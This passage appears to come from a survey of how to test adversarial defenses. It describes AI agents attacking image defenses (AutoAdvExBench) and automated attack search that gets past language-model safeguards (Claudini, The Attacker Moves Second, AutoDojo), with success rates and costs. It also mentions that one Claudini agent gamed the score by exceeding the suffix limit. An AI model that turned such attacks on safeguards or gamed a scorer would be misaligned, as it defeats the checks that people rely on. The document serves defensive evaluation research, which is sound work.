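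Trimming a good attack suite introduces less error. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left FAB out of AutoAttack and cut the steps from 100 to 40, which raised the reported accuracies by about 0.5 points. The paper argues that its comparisons are still fair because every model got the same shortened test. This holds only if the error is about the same for each model. An extra half point would also lift the early-stopped model from 65th to 62nd place on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

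More computation may improve an attack very little. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) tried an extended version of AutoAttack on one model, which took over five times as much computation and raised the attack's success by only 0.08%. With that much extra computation, an evaluator would usually learn more by designing an attack for the particular defense.

### Agents that try to break defenses

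Adaptive attacks are scarce mainly because they need experts, so researchers have tested whether AI agents can do the work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 implementations of image defenses from published research code and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. The agent gets a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions within the perturbation limit. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The benchmark doesn't cap computation, which is appropriate for a test of models.

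In the final version, from July 2025, the best ensemble of agents broke 87% of the teaching examples but only 37% of the real defenses. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching examples but only 13% of the real defenses. AI coding ability has improved greatly since then, so current agents could probably do far better.

The agents often failed before the attack itself began. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues recorded how many of the 51 real defenses Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed each stage for.

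| Stage | Defenses completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Get gradients through it | 22 |
| Carry out a single-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out an iterative attack | 11 |

Twenty defenses dropped out because the agent couldn't get the model to run in the required form. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. These failures are not evidence for or against the defenses' robustness.

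A perfect agent wouldn't reach 100% either. The top model on RobustBench classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under the strongest known attack, so it wouldn't count as broken. The agent's benchmark deliberately includes few adversarially trained models like this one, but some of its other defenses may also be sound.

### Automated search as a minimum test

*Claudini* argues that claims of robustness for a new defense aren't credible unless it at least survives an automated search for attacks by AI agents. Attacks written by its own agents succeeded on 80% of held-out harmful requests against a safeguard model, compared with 48% for the best published attack. A developer who tested with only published attacks would have seriously underestimated the risk.

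Other work on language models also found defenses weaker than earlier tests suggested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 well-known defenses with adaptive attacks, including some by human attackers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero. *AutoDojo* (2026) used an automated search to get past four of five defenses that had withstood a fixed set of attacks. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, ordinary coding assistants read the code of three recent defenses and raised attack success by up to 50–60%.

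The tests are also cheap. The agents in the earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench* cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, far less than an expert's time, so expense is a poor reason for a developer to skip such a test.

The main objection is that people may treat a pass as proof that a defense works. An agent can fail because of an outdated library, as many did in *AutoAdvExBench*, and the defense's developer could then report the failure as evidence of robustness. A fair report would include how far the agent got, and a search that never obtained working gradients shouldn't count as a test.

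The strength of the test also depends on what the agent starts with. In one *Claudini* experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered the training loss to 0.12 when it had a library of 33 published attacks, but only to 2.12 when it had GCG and internet access. Developers could weaken the test, even by accident, by giving the agent too little to work with, so they would need to report the agent, its starting library and its budget.

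Agents can also game the score, as one *Claudini* agent did when it exceeded the suffix limit. A separate program therefore has to check every reported success against the threat model. With language models, a judge also has to assess the answers.
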